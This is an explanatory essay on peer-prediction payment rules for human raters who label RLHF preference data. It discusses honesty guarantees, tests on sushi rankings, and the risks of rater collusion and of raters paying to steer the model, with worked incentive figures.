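Two recent designs apply peer prediction to RLHF-style data. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) pays each rater for comparing a single pair of responses. It assumes that if A is better than B, A should beat a third response more often than B does. Suppose A beats the third response in 70% of comparisons and B beats it in 50%. A rater who picks A could earn one unit when a peer prefers A to the third response, and lose one unit when another peer prefers B to it. Picking A then earns 0.2 units on average, while picking B reverses the payments and loses 0.2.

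In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask raters to rank several items. They pay a rater for each pair ordered the same way as a peer's and deduct for each pair ordered the opposite way. Plain agreement is enough because they assume that nothing distinguishes the items in advance. Each order of a pair then has an overall frequency of 50%, so dividing by frequency would change nothing.

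They prove that an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as a false one. This is stronger than a guarantee about average pay, which matters if, for example, raters need a minimum score to be hired again.

The proof also assumes that all raters see noisy versions of the same underlying order. This is reasonable when they judge which summary is more accurate or which mathematical proof is clearer, but not when their tastes differ. A rater who likes short answers and knows that most people like long ones should expect to disagree with their peers on many pairs, and would earn more by ranking the long answers first.

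Chen and colleagues tested the payments on simulated rankings and on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. In the simulations, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to earn at least any given amount, as the theory predicts. This didn't hold for every amount on the sushi data, but the real rankings still earned high payments much more often than random ones. Payments also fell steadily as the researchers scrambled a ranking more.

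Raters who knew the most popular ranking, the one that best matches a randomly chosen peer, would be more tempted to report it than a random ranking. On average, they couldn't earn more by reporting their own tastes. Sushi preferences differ, so these raters would have a reason to hide their own preferences.

None of these studies paid people for their answers under the new rules. The sushi rankings and the datasets used in *Carrot and Stick* already existed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people, scoring a model's answer by how well it helps another model predict a third model's answer. It is still unknown whether preference raters would understand such payments, trust them and answer more honestly.

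### Agreeing on a false answer

Peer prediction makes honesty the best response to honest peers, but raters may earn more by all giving the same answer. In the example with A and B, honest raters match each other 64% of the time. If any match pays 1, they could raise their average pay from 0.64 to 1 by always reporting A.

Dividing the payment by a fixed frequency can make this worse. Honest raters earn 1.14 on average, but if everyone reports B, each earns $1/0.3=3.33$. The developer can remove this temptation by calculating the frequencies from raters' reports across many questions. If everyone always reports B, B's frequency becomes 100% and the payment falls to 1.

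A small group can also start a wider shift toward B while the frequencies stay fixed. Once about 6% of raters have agreed to report B whatever they think, a rater who holds A and knows about the agreement earns more by reporting B too. One person with many accounts could act as the group.

Chen and colleagues suggest showing each rater the items in a different order, and rephrasing chatbot responses, so that raters can't all agree to pick "the first one". They prove that honesty then earns the highest reward among strategies that don't identify items in such ways, apart from one in which everyone reverses their entire ranking. Raters can still coordinate on something easy to see, as in Chen and colleagues' example of people who should judge the quality of peer reviews but rank them by the authors' institutions. Raters could also agree to prefer the longer chatbot response, and shuffling wouldn't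 prevent it.

### When steering the model is worth more than the pay

All of these payments rely on the assumption that raters care only about money. To keep a rater honest who also cares about the model, lying has to lose them more pay than steering the model is worth to them. Peer-prediction payments depend only on how the answers match, so they don't rise with a report's effect on other people, as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charges do.

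Suppose a rater prefers A but reports B to bury A. Under the frequency rule, each false label costs the rater 0.20 units of expected pay. If the rater would give $50 to move the model by lying on 500 labels, each lie is worth 10 cents. To keep the rater honest, the developer has to set the unit at 49 cents or more, which means paying an average of 56 cents per label. If the change is worth $10,000 to the rater, the average payment rises to $112 per label.

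Subtracting a fixed amount from every payment would lower the developer's costs without weakening the incentive, but raters who failed to match their peer would then owe the developer money. Large groups also help, because one person's labels usually have little effect on the model, so most people would pay little to change it. People with a strong cause or a commercial interest would need larger payments to stay honest. The developer doesn't know who they are, so it would have to offer every rater enough to keep the most determined one honest.
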